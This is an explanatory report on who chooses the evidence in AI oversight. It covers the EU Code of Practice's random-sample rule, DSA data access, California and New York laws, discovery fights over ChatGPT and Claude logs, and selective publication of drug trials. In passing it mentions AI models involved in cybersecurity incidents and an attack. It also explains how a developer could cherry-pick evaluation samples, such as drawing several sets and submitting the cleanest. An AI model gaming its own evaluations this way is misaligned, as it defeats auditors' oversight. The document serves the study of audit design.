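The Code of Practice is the only one of these rules that requires random selection. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers who don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to give the AI Office a Model Report before they release a model. For each relevant test, the report must include "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs", which can be single answers or the full record of an agent's run. The developer must also include any particular runs that "materially inform" the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office later asks for more, the developer must supply "a sufficiently large number" of random samples.

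Five is very few. If all five runs are clean, the highest fault rate they leave open at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)^5 = 0.05, which is 45%. (The rule of three would give 60%, because the approximation is poor for such small samples.)

| Share of runs that are bad | Chance that 5 random runs include a bad one | 100 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
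| 10% | 41% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 95% |

A report on 20 tests would contain 100 samples, which helps if the same fault appears in every test. If it appears in only one, the other 95 samples are no use.

The stated purpose of the samples is to help others interpret the results, and five may be enough for that. Readers can see what the questions looked like, how the model answered and whether the grading made sense. Five samples can expose a badly built test. Half of the tasks in the airline customer service test were faulty, so five chosen at random would very probably have included a faulty one. But five samples can't show that a model is safe. The requirement to add important runs helps a little, although the developer decides which runs are important.

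The developer also draws the sample, and the Code does not require it to show how. Suppose 10% of the runs in a test are bad. A single random draw of five runs will contain no bad ones 59% of the time. If the developer draws two sets and submits the better one, the chance of submitting a set with no bad runs rises to 83%, and with three sets it rises to 93%. Nobody could detect the extra draws from the five submitted runs alone.

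The developer also judges which tests are "relevant". The requirement covers only tests, so it does not give the AI Office a random sample of what the model did for customers. A model that stays inside the company needs no Model Report, so the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would not have needed one while it stayed there.

The AI Office's right to ask for more samples could fix the largest of these problems, since the Code doesn't limit the number. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of runs, the Office would need about 300 samples from the test. It could also ask for the list of runs and choose which ones to see, though a developer might object that the Code's wording has the developer "provide" random samples. Either request would work only if the transcripts still exist. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their tests, including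 the results, for at least ten years after release, but the description need not include every transcript.

The Code handles incidents differently. Signatories must have ways of recording information about serious incidents in advance because, according to the Code's introduction, it "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of the incident. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and keep the relevant documentation for five years. The report must describe the material that shows the model's involvement but doesn't have to include it, so the AI Office initially reads the company's account.

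Once a model is on the market, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to it, to its chain of thought where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code doesn't give these evaluators a right to see the company's logs. Signatories can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. The terms of METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report were weaker because they allowed a veto, but METR was reviewing an internal document, and this part of the Code covers only tests of released models.

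The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary at most, and the summary need not include the random samples.

### Letting researchers specify the data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act comes closest to letting outsiders choose the records. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who study risks to society can get data that is already public on the platform or apply for data that isn't (European Commission, 2025).

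For non-public data, the researchers describe what they need in an application to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify. *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*, from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, lists internal company documents and people's histories of personalised recommendations as examples of what they could request. The platform therefore doesn't choose the researchers or the question. It can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to meet the researchers' need.

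Researchers can't request data they don't know exists. The Commission partly addressed this problem in a delegated act, a set of detailed rules adopted in July 2025. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, notes that the act specifies what platforms must publish about their data to support requests. Platforms must also document the data they hand over. An AI auditor with an equivalent right would start with a catalogue of the developer's logs. METR did not have such a catalogue when it arrived at OpenAI.

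The rules for non-public data took effect on October 29, 2025, according to Agence Europe (2025), so most early experience is with public data. The Weizenbaum Institute reports that researchers ran into inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data in the first year. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) found that significant legal, technical and organisational barriers remained. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, does much of the work because most of the large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

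In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers. X's terms of service barred even eligible researchers from collecting its public data themselves. X's duties under the Act had begun more than two years earlier.

A platform can also hand over the wrong data by accident. Facebook had given researchers a huge dataset on how people interacted with links, through a partnership called Social Science One. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared it with Facebook's published report on its most widely viewed posts, and the figures didn't match. The New York Times reported in September that Facebook had then admitted the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. These people probably used the site quite differently from the rest.

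The dataset left out half of US users, so if 40% of the users in it had clicked on a false story, the share among all US users could have been anywhere from 20% to 70%. Researchers had been working with the dataset for more than a year before the error was found. Giglietto found it because Facebook had published a second set of figures. METR similarly used the message board to measure what was missing from OpenAI's transcripts.

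Article 40 covers only the largest platforms and search engines, so it would not help anyone study most AI logs. The amended AI Act provides for AI systems that are themselves designated as such a platform or search engine, and researchers could apply for data on those systems. They would have no right to a developer's internal test logs.

### California and New York State

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on companies' own descriptions. Large developers of advanced models must publish a safety framework. When they release a model, they must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessment and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use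 internally, which the EU's Model Reports do not always cover.

The law doesn't specify what to log or require an independent audit. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. A developer that invents a result therefore risks a penalty, but one that summarises only its favourable results, accurately, is much harder to catch because the state receives the summary and not the runs behind it.

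SB 53 is better on redactions. A developer that redacts a published document must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the original for five years. Investigators would then know that something was missing and could go to court to get it. The rule does not cover evidence that the developer never put in the document.

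The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep records of their safety tests while a model was in use and for five years afterwards. The records would have needed enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests, so an auditor could have checked a company's chosen results by producing new ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them.

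### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly independent audit of any automated tool that largely decides whom they hire or promote, but it lets the company supply the evidence. The auditor calculates what share of each sex and ethnic group the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city sets no pass mark.

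The auditor can do this arithmetic correctly on unrepresentative data. The employer or the software vendor supplies the figures, and the city's rules let several employers share one audit based on their combined data. Suppose one employer's tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.6. Four other employers use the tool on the same numbers of men and women and select 20% of each. In the combined data, the tool selects 20% of men and 18.4% of women, a ratio of 0.92. All five employers can publish that figure, including the one whose own ratio was 0.6. The ratios also exclude people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown, though the summary must state how many there were.

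For *Auditing Work*, Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who worked under the law and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. Many companies also decided their tools were exempt, because the city had narrowly defined which tools the law covered.

That exemption makes a missing audit hard to interpret. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits, and they found 18. The other 373 employers may have broken the law, used no such tool or decided that their tool didn't count, and an outsider can't tell which. An employer with a bad result can therefore leave it unpublished without being identified, as Dye's model would suggest. This makes the 18 published audits weak evidence about hiring tools in general, even if every figure in them is right.

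Enforcement did little to change this. The city's consumer protection agency relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in the first two years. When it reviewed 32 companies itself, it found one case of non-compliance. Auditors from the state comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and reported in December 2025 finding at least 17 possible cases.

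## How do courts decide who picks the records?

AI laws mostly let the company choose the records, but courts have handled the same problem in lawsuits for decades. Under a process called discovery, each side in a US civil case must hand over relevant documents when the other side asks, even if they damage its own case. Federal rules limit discovery to material relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, so a judge can refuse a request that would cost far more than it is worth.

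The side that holds the documents normally searches them. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute whose guidance American judges often follow, states in its Principle 6 that the responding party is best placed to choose the methods for producing its own electronic records. That party knows where the records are, usually pays for the search, and needs to withhold confidential legal advice. Its lawyer must also sign the response after a reasonable inquiry, and a judge can punish a false certification.

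In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), a federal court applied this principle to the choice of search method. Pauline Hyles, who was suing the city for discrimination, wanted it to look for relevant documents with machine-learning software instead of keywords. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck thought the software was the better tool but refused to force the city to use it. The city's search had to be reasonable but didn't have to be the best available, and Hyles could come back to court if the results were inadequate.

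### How the software ranks documents

The software Hyles wanted is known as technology-assisted review. It usually works like this:

1. Lawyers read some of the documents and label each one relevant or irrelevant.
2. The software learns which words and other features go with each label, then ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
3. The lawyers read from the top of the ranking. In newer systems, the software learns from each batch they label and updates the ranking.
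4. When new batches contain few relevant documents, the lawyers stop and set the rest aside unread.

The responding party's own lawyers usually label the documents and decide when to stop reviewing. If they label a borderline email irrelevant, the software may push thousands of similar emails down the ranking. Stopping early saves money and lowers the chance of finding something harmful to their client.

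One response is to let the other side see the training documents. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis* (2012), an early case in which Peck approved the software, the defendant agreed to show the plaintiffs all the training documents except privileged ones, including those that were irrelevant. But in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck pointed out that the training could be checked in other ways, such as estimating afterwards how much the search had missed.

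### Checking the discarded documents

Lawyers make that estimate with an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents. Suppose the search discards a million documents, and a sample of 1,500 contains 15 relevant ones, or 1%. That implies the search missed about 10,000. If it found 40,000 relevant documents out of a total of about 50,000, its recall is about 80%.

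The estimate is rough because it is based on only 15 documents. The 95% interval for the share of discarded documents that are relevant is about 0.56% to 1.64%, so the search could have missed between 5,600 and 16,400 relevant documents. Recall could therefore be between 71% and 88%.

An elusion rate alone is a poor measure of recall. If the search had found only 2,000 relevant documents, the same 1% elusion rate would mean a recall of 17%. Even if a sample of 1,500 contains no relevant documents, the search could still have missed about 2,000. That hardly matters if the search found 40,000, but if it found only 2,000, it could have missed half of the relevant documents.

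The test also depends on who decides what is relevant, because a lawyer who wrongly rejected a document the first time may reject it again. The protocol in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), in which buyers accused chicken producers of fixing prices, was more thorough. A lawyer who knew the case well would read 3,000 documents from three piles, without knowing which pile each came from or how the first reviewers had labelled it. The following example uses the protocol's sample sizes with invented results.

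| Pile | Documents in the pile | Documents in the sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 50,000 | 500 | 450 | 45,000 |
| Reviewers read and rejected | 150,000 | 500 | 15 | 4,500 |
| Nobody read | 800,000 | 2,000 | 15 | 6,000 |

Recall is 45,000 out of 55,500, or 81%. Testing only the unread pile would have given an estimate of 88%, because it would not have counted the reviewers' mistakes. The responding party also had to give its opponents the results and any missed relevant documents found in the sample, unless they were privileged.

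Under the protocol, recall of about 70% to 80% was consistent with a good review, though the quantity and nature of the missed documents also mattered. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity runs found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%. Recall that is acceptable for thousands of overlapping business emails can be far too low for a handful of serious incidents.

### Who should pay for the check

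In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), a dispute over the price of a drug, the two sides agreed on keywords but not on whether to test a sample of the documents the keywords had excluded. The defendants argued that the test was burdensome and that nobody had shown anything wrong with their search. Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston ordered it anyway. He set a confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of two percentage points, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents.

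Reviewing 2,400 documents at a minute each would take 40 hours, which is little in a large antitrust case but could be too much in a dispute over a few thousand dollars. Reading 2,400 long agent transcripts would take far longer. Responding parties also complain, with some reason, that these checks lead to further litigation over how a search was run. But Johnston's opponents were asking for something nearly impossible, since plaintiffs can rarely show what is missing from documents they haven't seen.

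### The fight over ChatGPT logs

The fullest court record of a dispute over AI logs comes from The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, filed in December 2023. The proceedings in Manhattan now combine 16 lawsuits by news organisations and authors, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang manages discovery, and the parties can object to her rulings before District Judge Sidney Stein.

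In May 2024, the news plaintiffs asked for chats related to their content. OpenAI (2025) later explained that it compresses older chats for storage and would have to unpack billions of them to search their text. The two sides therefore agreed to work from a sample.

The plaintiffs first proposed more than 1.4 billion chats, then asked the court for 120 million. They eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, while keeping the right to ask for more. In August 2025, the plaintiffs picked almost 20 million chats from a list of metadata that OpenAI had compiled and given them.

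The plaintiffs and their expert had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of chats would involve the plaintiffs' work. At those rates, a sample of 20 million chats would contain between 200 and 1,200 relevant ones.

In October, OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. It would look for agreed search terms and for runs of words that matched the plaintiffs' articles. For the other chats, it would use classifiers to show what people were using ChatGPT for, without revealing the text. The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of going back on a deal to produce the whole sample, but OpenAI denied making one.

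In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats, and in December she refused to reconsider. She asked why OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying the whole sample if it never meant to hand it over. She reasoned that OpenAI had either changed its mind or done the work for some other reason, such as a discovery tactic, and wrote that "neither bode well for OpenAI". OpenAI replied that it always de-identifies chats before analysing their content.

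On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld Wang's orders. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he found no authority requiring a judge to order the least burdensome form of discovery. He could overturn her decision only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law, so he didn't have to decide whether he would have chosen the same method.

### Why chats without matches mattered

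OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine that allows some use of copyrighted work without permission. Courts consider, among other factors, the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI relies partly on the many ways people use ChatGPT that have nothing to do with the plaintiffs' articles, so Wang found that chats without any copying were also relevant.

If OpenAI had handed over 1,000 matches, the plaintiffs could have shown that copying occurred. But they could not have independently examined the other 19,999,000 chats, which OpenAI could still have used to argue that copying was rare. A search for matching words can also miss a summary that saves someone from reading an article but copies little of its wording.

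OpenAI's classifiers might have answered some questions about ordinary use, but OpenAI would have been running them, and its opponents would have had trouble testing other explanations. National Law Review notes that an offer to run the search and send the results reduces the burden but also shifts control.

An elusion test would not have fixed this. Suppose OpenAI's search found 1,000 relevant chats and missed another 1,000. About one in 20,000 of the discarded chats would be relevant, so the plaintiffs would have to read 60,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one. With the whole sample, they could run a different search and see whether it turned up anything new.

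OpenAI still had a reasonable argument on privacy. It cited *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), in which another judge in the same district had limited production to user chats that matched search terms. It also complained that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's logs from a tool that used OpenAI's models, even though the Times was a party to the case and ChatGPT's users were not.

### Privacy and 19 billion redactions

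The News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's concern for its users "simply a pretext". Wang considered the users' interests sincere, but thought three safeguards were enough: reducing the number of chats from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order what the parties could do with the data. Stein agreed. OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but he thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim than the people recorded because they had given their chats to the company voluntarily.

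OpenAI objected that removing names and numbers leaves plenty of private information, such as medical details or a trading strategy. When it produced the sample in December 2025, it removed much more than names, using an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing the next month, Wang said the data was "unusable" and mentioned 15.4 million logs, which would mean an average of more than 1,200 redactions per log.

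OpenAI produced a less redacted version on January 22, 2026, about a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In their July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) said that some of their own names and web domains were still hidden, which made it harder to search for their articles. OpenAI had described the original redactions as "intentionally robust". Even if OpenAI meant only to protect users, the redactions undid much of the benefit of letting the plaintiffs choose the chats.

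### Records that disappeared from the sample

The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI changed which chats were in the sample. In May 2025, Wang had ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). OpenAI publicly fought the order, calling it an invasion of privacy.

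The plaintiffs say OpenAI nevertheless deleted more than a million of their chosen chats before it could retrieve them, and replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The replacements make up about 9% of the sample, although the plaintiffs put the figure at 10%.

The plaintiffs say the replacements left the sample with too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question, which would matter because some of those pages were their articles. Even if this claim is wrong, the replacements could have damaged the sample. If only 0.006% of chats are relevant, the 9% of the sample that was replaced is easily large enough to have held more relevant chats than the rest. To rule this out, the plaintiffs would need to know why each chat was lost or have other evidence of what was in it.

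Wang also ordered a sampling exercise to investigate the lost evidence. OpenAI searched tables that store recent chats in searchable form, but the results are blacked out in the public version of the plaintiffs' motion.

### The 88 million older chats

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these chats predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Wang's order was short, and she left the detailed reasons for a later opinion.

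This dispute was about the sampling frame. Suppose ChatGPT copied an article in one of every 10,000 chats before the filter and one of every 100,000 afterwards. If a tenth of the sample came from before the filter, the average rate would be about one in 53,000. That figure could be accurate for the whole period, but it would be less than a fifth of the rate before the filter, when copying was most common.

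OpenAI had called the older datasets incomplete and unrepresentative, and said it had drawn them from the same body of chats as the 20 million. Even if both points were true, the datasets could still be useful. They were a poor guide to ChatGPT's use as a whole, but the plaintiffs wanted to know what it did without the filter. However, none of the older chats involved fetching web pages.

Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, described the 88 million chats as recently discovered. According to the plaintiffs' motion, they consisted of two collections, one of 78 million chats and one of 10 million. OpenAI had assembled and de-identified the larger one by June 2023, before the Times sued, for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study how its models reproduced text.

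In May 2026, OpenAI told the plaintiffs that the larger collection had been available to them since April 2025, on a computer it had set up for inspecting training data. The plaintiffs replied that OpenAI had either forgotten the collection was there or hidden it. If OpenAI is right about the date, it had spent months opposing the release of data the plaintiffs could already read. A catalogue of its datasets would have saved both sides a lot of trouble.

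### The request for sanctions

Federal judges can punish a party that disobeys a discovery order by barring it from using certain evidence or by treating a disputed fact as proven. If a party loses electronic records it should have kept, and the loss harms its opponent, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the party that lost them.

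These rules address the excuse that a company has no records, which weakens the economic argument for disclosure. Once a company should expect a lawsuit, it has a duty to keep relevant records. It can still lose them innocently, but its ordinary deletion schedule alone doesn't excuse their absence.

The plaintiffs asked Wang's court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to find that its logs contain substantial copying of their work. They also want the jury to hear about the deletions, and want OpenAI to pay their costs. In their motion, they repeat the accusation that OpenAI hid its ability to search chats for two years. They rely heavily on an OpenAI witness who had to testify again in April 2026, after Wang found he had been poorly prepared the first time.

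The plaintiffs want to keep using the sample as a source of examples. A sample with missing records can still prove that ChatGPT copied an article, so their position is less inconsistent than it looks.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that the company accused the plaintiffs of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent millions of dollars on the production. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers much of the disputed conduct routine in a heavily fought case.

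OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists court filings up to October 2026 and mentions no ruling on sanctions, but the company chose what to include. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that in early November the parties were still waiting for the court to decide whether it could settle the fair use question without a trial.

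### The sample in Concord v. Anthropic

Concord and other music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics, and the judge addressed the sample early. In a discovery order of March 25, 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen told Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample of Claude's prompts and outputs from a six-month dataset. The sample had to include records from before and after the lawsuit began, and Anthropic had to keep each output with its prompt.

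Van Keulen also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample did not represent the larger dataset. Without that rule, a company could wait for the results and attack the sample only if it disliked them.

The parties then disagreed about the sample's size. Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* reports that Anthropic offered one million records, with a relative margin of error of 25%, while the publishers wanted 24.4 million, with a margin of 5%. Anthropic had assumed that 0.006% of records would be relevant. At that rate, the three sample sizes the court considered or chose would compare as follows.

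| Sample | Relevant records expected | Relative margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million, Anthropic's offer | 60 | 25% |
| 5 million, the court's choice | 300 | 11% |
| 24.4 million, the publishers' request | 1,464 | 5% |

In the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), the publishers objected to using one rate for every kind of record because some things they wanted to find were much rarer, such as an Anthropic founder using Claude to search for the publishers' lyrics. Their objection was reasonable, but even 24.4 million random records could easily miss one person's chats. Searching the founder's account would have been more sensible.

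In May 2025, Judge van Keulen ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million prompt-output pairs in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic*. Judge Wang later cited this decision against OpenAI. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered to produce its whole agreed sample, so van Keulen had never had to weigh users' privacy against a company's refusal. The distinction is fair, and it makes *Concord* a weaker precedent than it would seem from the similar sample sizes.

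Anthropic also wanted to know how the publishers had found their own evidence. Van Keulen at first refused to make the publishers hand over their investigators' prompts. In December 2025, she ordered them to hand over the prompts from the investigation done after the suit began, because they were now relying on it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision magistrate judge allows deposition of Anthropic CEO Amodei* (2025) quotes her order for all the prompts and outputs, "negative as well as positive", and says Anthropic could also learn how many prompts the investigators had tried.

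The investigators' failed prompts matter because 50 successes in 60 attempts mean something different from 50 in 60,000. The same applies when an AI auditor publishes only the attacks that worked. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) shows that by August 2026, Anthropic was asking for judgment in the case without a trial.

### What auditors can borrow

An auditor can let a developer run the search if someone independent then reads a random sample of the records the developer discarded, without knowing how the developer labelled each one. This works best for fairly common problems. For very rare ones, the ChatGPT case suggests that auditors need to be able to search the whole collection themselves.

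Audit agreements could also copy van Keulen's rule by requiring the developer, before anyone sees the results, to accept that the sample is representative or explain why it isn't. The auditor should remain free to challenge the sample, because the developer knows more about where the records came from.

The courts' powers are much harder for auditors to copy. Judge Wang could order OpenAI to produce records over its objections, while METR could only request them. A company that disobeys a court order risks losing its defence. If it refuses a voluntary auditor's request, it may risk only criticism in the auditor's report, and it may be able to redact that criticism.

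Lawyers for the other side also have a strong motive to keep looking. The news plaintiffs counted at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings before they requested sanctions. An auditor who hopes the company will invite them back is unlikely to be that persistent.

The same motive makes opposing lawyers selective with their own evidence. In autumn 2026, OpenAI complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had cited a study without disclosing that they had paid for it. The court granted OpenAI's motion, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. Each side in a lawsuit can expose what the other leaves out, but an auditor has to look for evidence on both sides.

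Court discovery is also slow and often secret. The news plaintiffs first asked for ChatGPT logs in May 2024 and waited about twenty months for the less redacted sample. In the public copy of their sanctions motion, black bars cover much of what OpenAI's witness said about the company's own searches.

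## What did medicine learn from trial data that sponsors had selected?

Medical researchers have measured how misleading selected evidence was, which rarely happens when one side in a lawsuit accuses the other of picking its evidence. Drug companies sponsor many of the trials of their own products, and for decades they had a large say in which results doctors could read. Regulators saw much more, so outsiders can compare the results regulators saw with those doctors could read.

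### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Before a company runs a trial to support a new drug in the United States, it must register the trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and state how it will judge success. It must later submit the results and the raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) searched the medical journals for each trial in the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants.

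| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA considered 51% of the 74 trials positive. A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 of the trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The other 23 trials (31% of the total) were missing from the journals.

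Missing trials explain only about half of the gap. If the articles on all 51 published trials had matched the FDA's verdicts, 73% would have been positive. The rest of the rise, to 94%, came from 11 trials whose articles highlighted a favourable result instead of the measure the company had said it would judge the drug by. Nine of those articles left out the original measure altogether.

The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than they were. Turner and colleagues measured effect size, the average difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.31 across all the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher. The FDA's figures for the published trials alone give 0.37, so the missing trials account for 0.06 of the 0.10 increase and the way the journals reported the others accounts for 0.04. Every drug still beat placebo when the researchers combined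 its trials.

These numbers also show a limit of worst-case bounds. Someone who knew there were 74 trials but had only the journals could count the 23 missing trials first as all negative and then as all positive, which gives a range of 65% to 96% positive. The true figure, 51%, is outside that range because the bounds allow for any result in the missing trials but depend on the published ones being accurate. An auditor who knows exactly how many runs a developer withheld could make the same mistake by accepting the developer's own labels for the rest.

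Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. According to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*, the editor of the journal that published the study said the journal had been trying since 2002 to publish more negative results.

The researchers also counted trials as "not published" if they appeared only in articles that covered several trials at once. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found 32 with no article of their own. Only nine of these were completely unpublished, and the other 23 appeared in pooled articles. But only 12% of the pooled articles examined the original question of whether the drug beat placebo. One trial of the antidepressant duloxetine appeared in 44 of them. A developer that reports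 a single average over twenty tests can likewise say it has published all twenty.

### Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) partly because they expected it to prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. Much of the evidence for this came from a 2003 article by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues that pooled ten trials. Roche, which sells the drug, had funded the article, and only two of the ten trials had appeared in journals. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on the article in its review of flu drugs.

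In 2009, the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that Cochrane's reviewers had not seen most of the trials behind their conclusion. The reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche wanted a confidentiality agreement, which they would not sign, and then sent only parts of the trial reports. The medical journal *The BMJ* publicly took up the case, and in 2013 Roche agreed to release the full clinical study reports, which companies write for regulators and which can run to thousands of pages for a single trial.

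*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) was a new Cochrane review based on these reports instead of journal articles. It found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. Tamiflu did not clearly reduce hospital admissions, and it caused nausea and vomiting. Patients on the drug had fewer reported cases of pneumonia, but the trials that diagnosed pneumonia most carefully showed no clear reduction.

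Roche disagreed with the conclusions. In 2015, Joanna Dobson and colleagues published another analysis of the company's trials, with funding from Roche. They found that chest complications requiring antibiotics fell from 8.7% to 4.9% among patients with confirmed flu. The Cochrane team had put more weight on results for everyone treated, whether or not a test later confirmed flu, because doctors usually prescribe the drug before they know whether a patient has flu.

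The full reports narrowed the argument but did not settle it. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, a 2016 summary, describes general agreement that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day in otherwise healthy people. The two sides still disagreed about how it works. No randomised trials could show whether it prevents deaths, although studies of severely ill patients suggested that it does. Before 2013, outsiders could not debate these questions properly because only one side had the trial data.

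### Study 329

In the 1990s, the company that is now GSK ran a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, in 275 adolescents with depression. It randomly assigned them to paroxetine, placebo, or an older drug called imipramine. In 2001, Martin Keller and colleagues reported that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" in this age group.

An FDA reviewer concluded in 2002 that the Paxil study was a failed trial, because neither drug had clearly beaten placebo. According to Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug “ineffective and unsafe” for teens* (2015), doctors in the United States wrote more than two million Paxil prescriptions for children and adolescents that year. The regulator had recognized the sponsor's selection of data, but this did little to help doctors who read only the journal article.

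*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial using its protocol, the plan the company wrote before the trial began. Scores on a standard depression scale improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. None of the planned outcomes favoured either drug over placebo. The four outcomes that the 2001 article reported as significant were not in the protocol.

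The harms changed even more.

| Paroxetine group (93 patients) | 2001 article | Company's full report | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Adverse events of all kinds | 265 | 338 | 481 |

The article and the company's report had mostly labelled suicidal behaviour "emotional lability". The article also listed only adverse events that affected at least 5% of patients, so a problem could be left out if the company split it among several labels. The reanalysis counted all adverse events, including those in the weeks when patients were coming off the drug.

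The researchers needed more detailed records to count the drug's harms than to judge its efficacy. They agreed with every efficacy figure in the company's full report, so that report and the protocol were enough to show that the drug had not worked. To count the harms, they also needed the case report forms, in which doctors had recorded each patient's treatment. They found 159 adverse events in the 31 paroxetine forms they read, while the company's report listed 136 for the same patients.

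### How the request for the data went

Researchers usually have to apply for trial data like this, and Study 329 shows how much the terms can matter.

1. On June 14, 2013, the campaign behind the reanalysis asked GSK whether it would correct any of its misreported trials. GSK did not offer to.
2. On October 28, the researchers sent GSK their plan for the analysis. GSK approved it 37 days later.
3. GSK gave them access to patients' data through a remote desktop, a window onto a computer they could use but not copy from. After further negotiation, it added about 77,000 pages of case report forms with identifying details removed.
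4. The researchers analysed the data inside that system, using statistical software that GSK supplied. They could view only one page of the forms at a time and could not print or annotate them.
5. *The BMJ* published the results in September 2015, 27 months after the first request.

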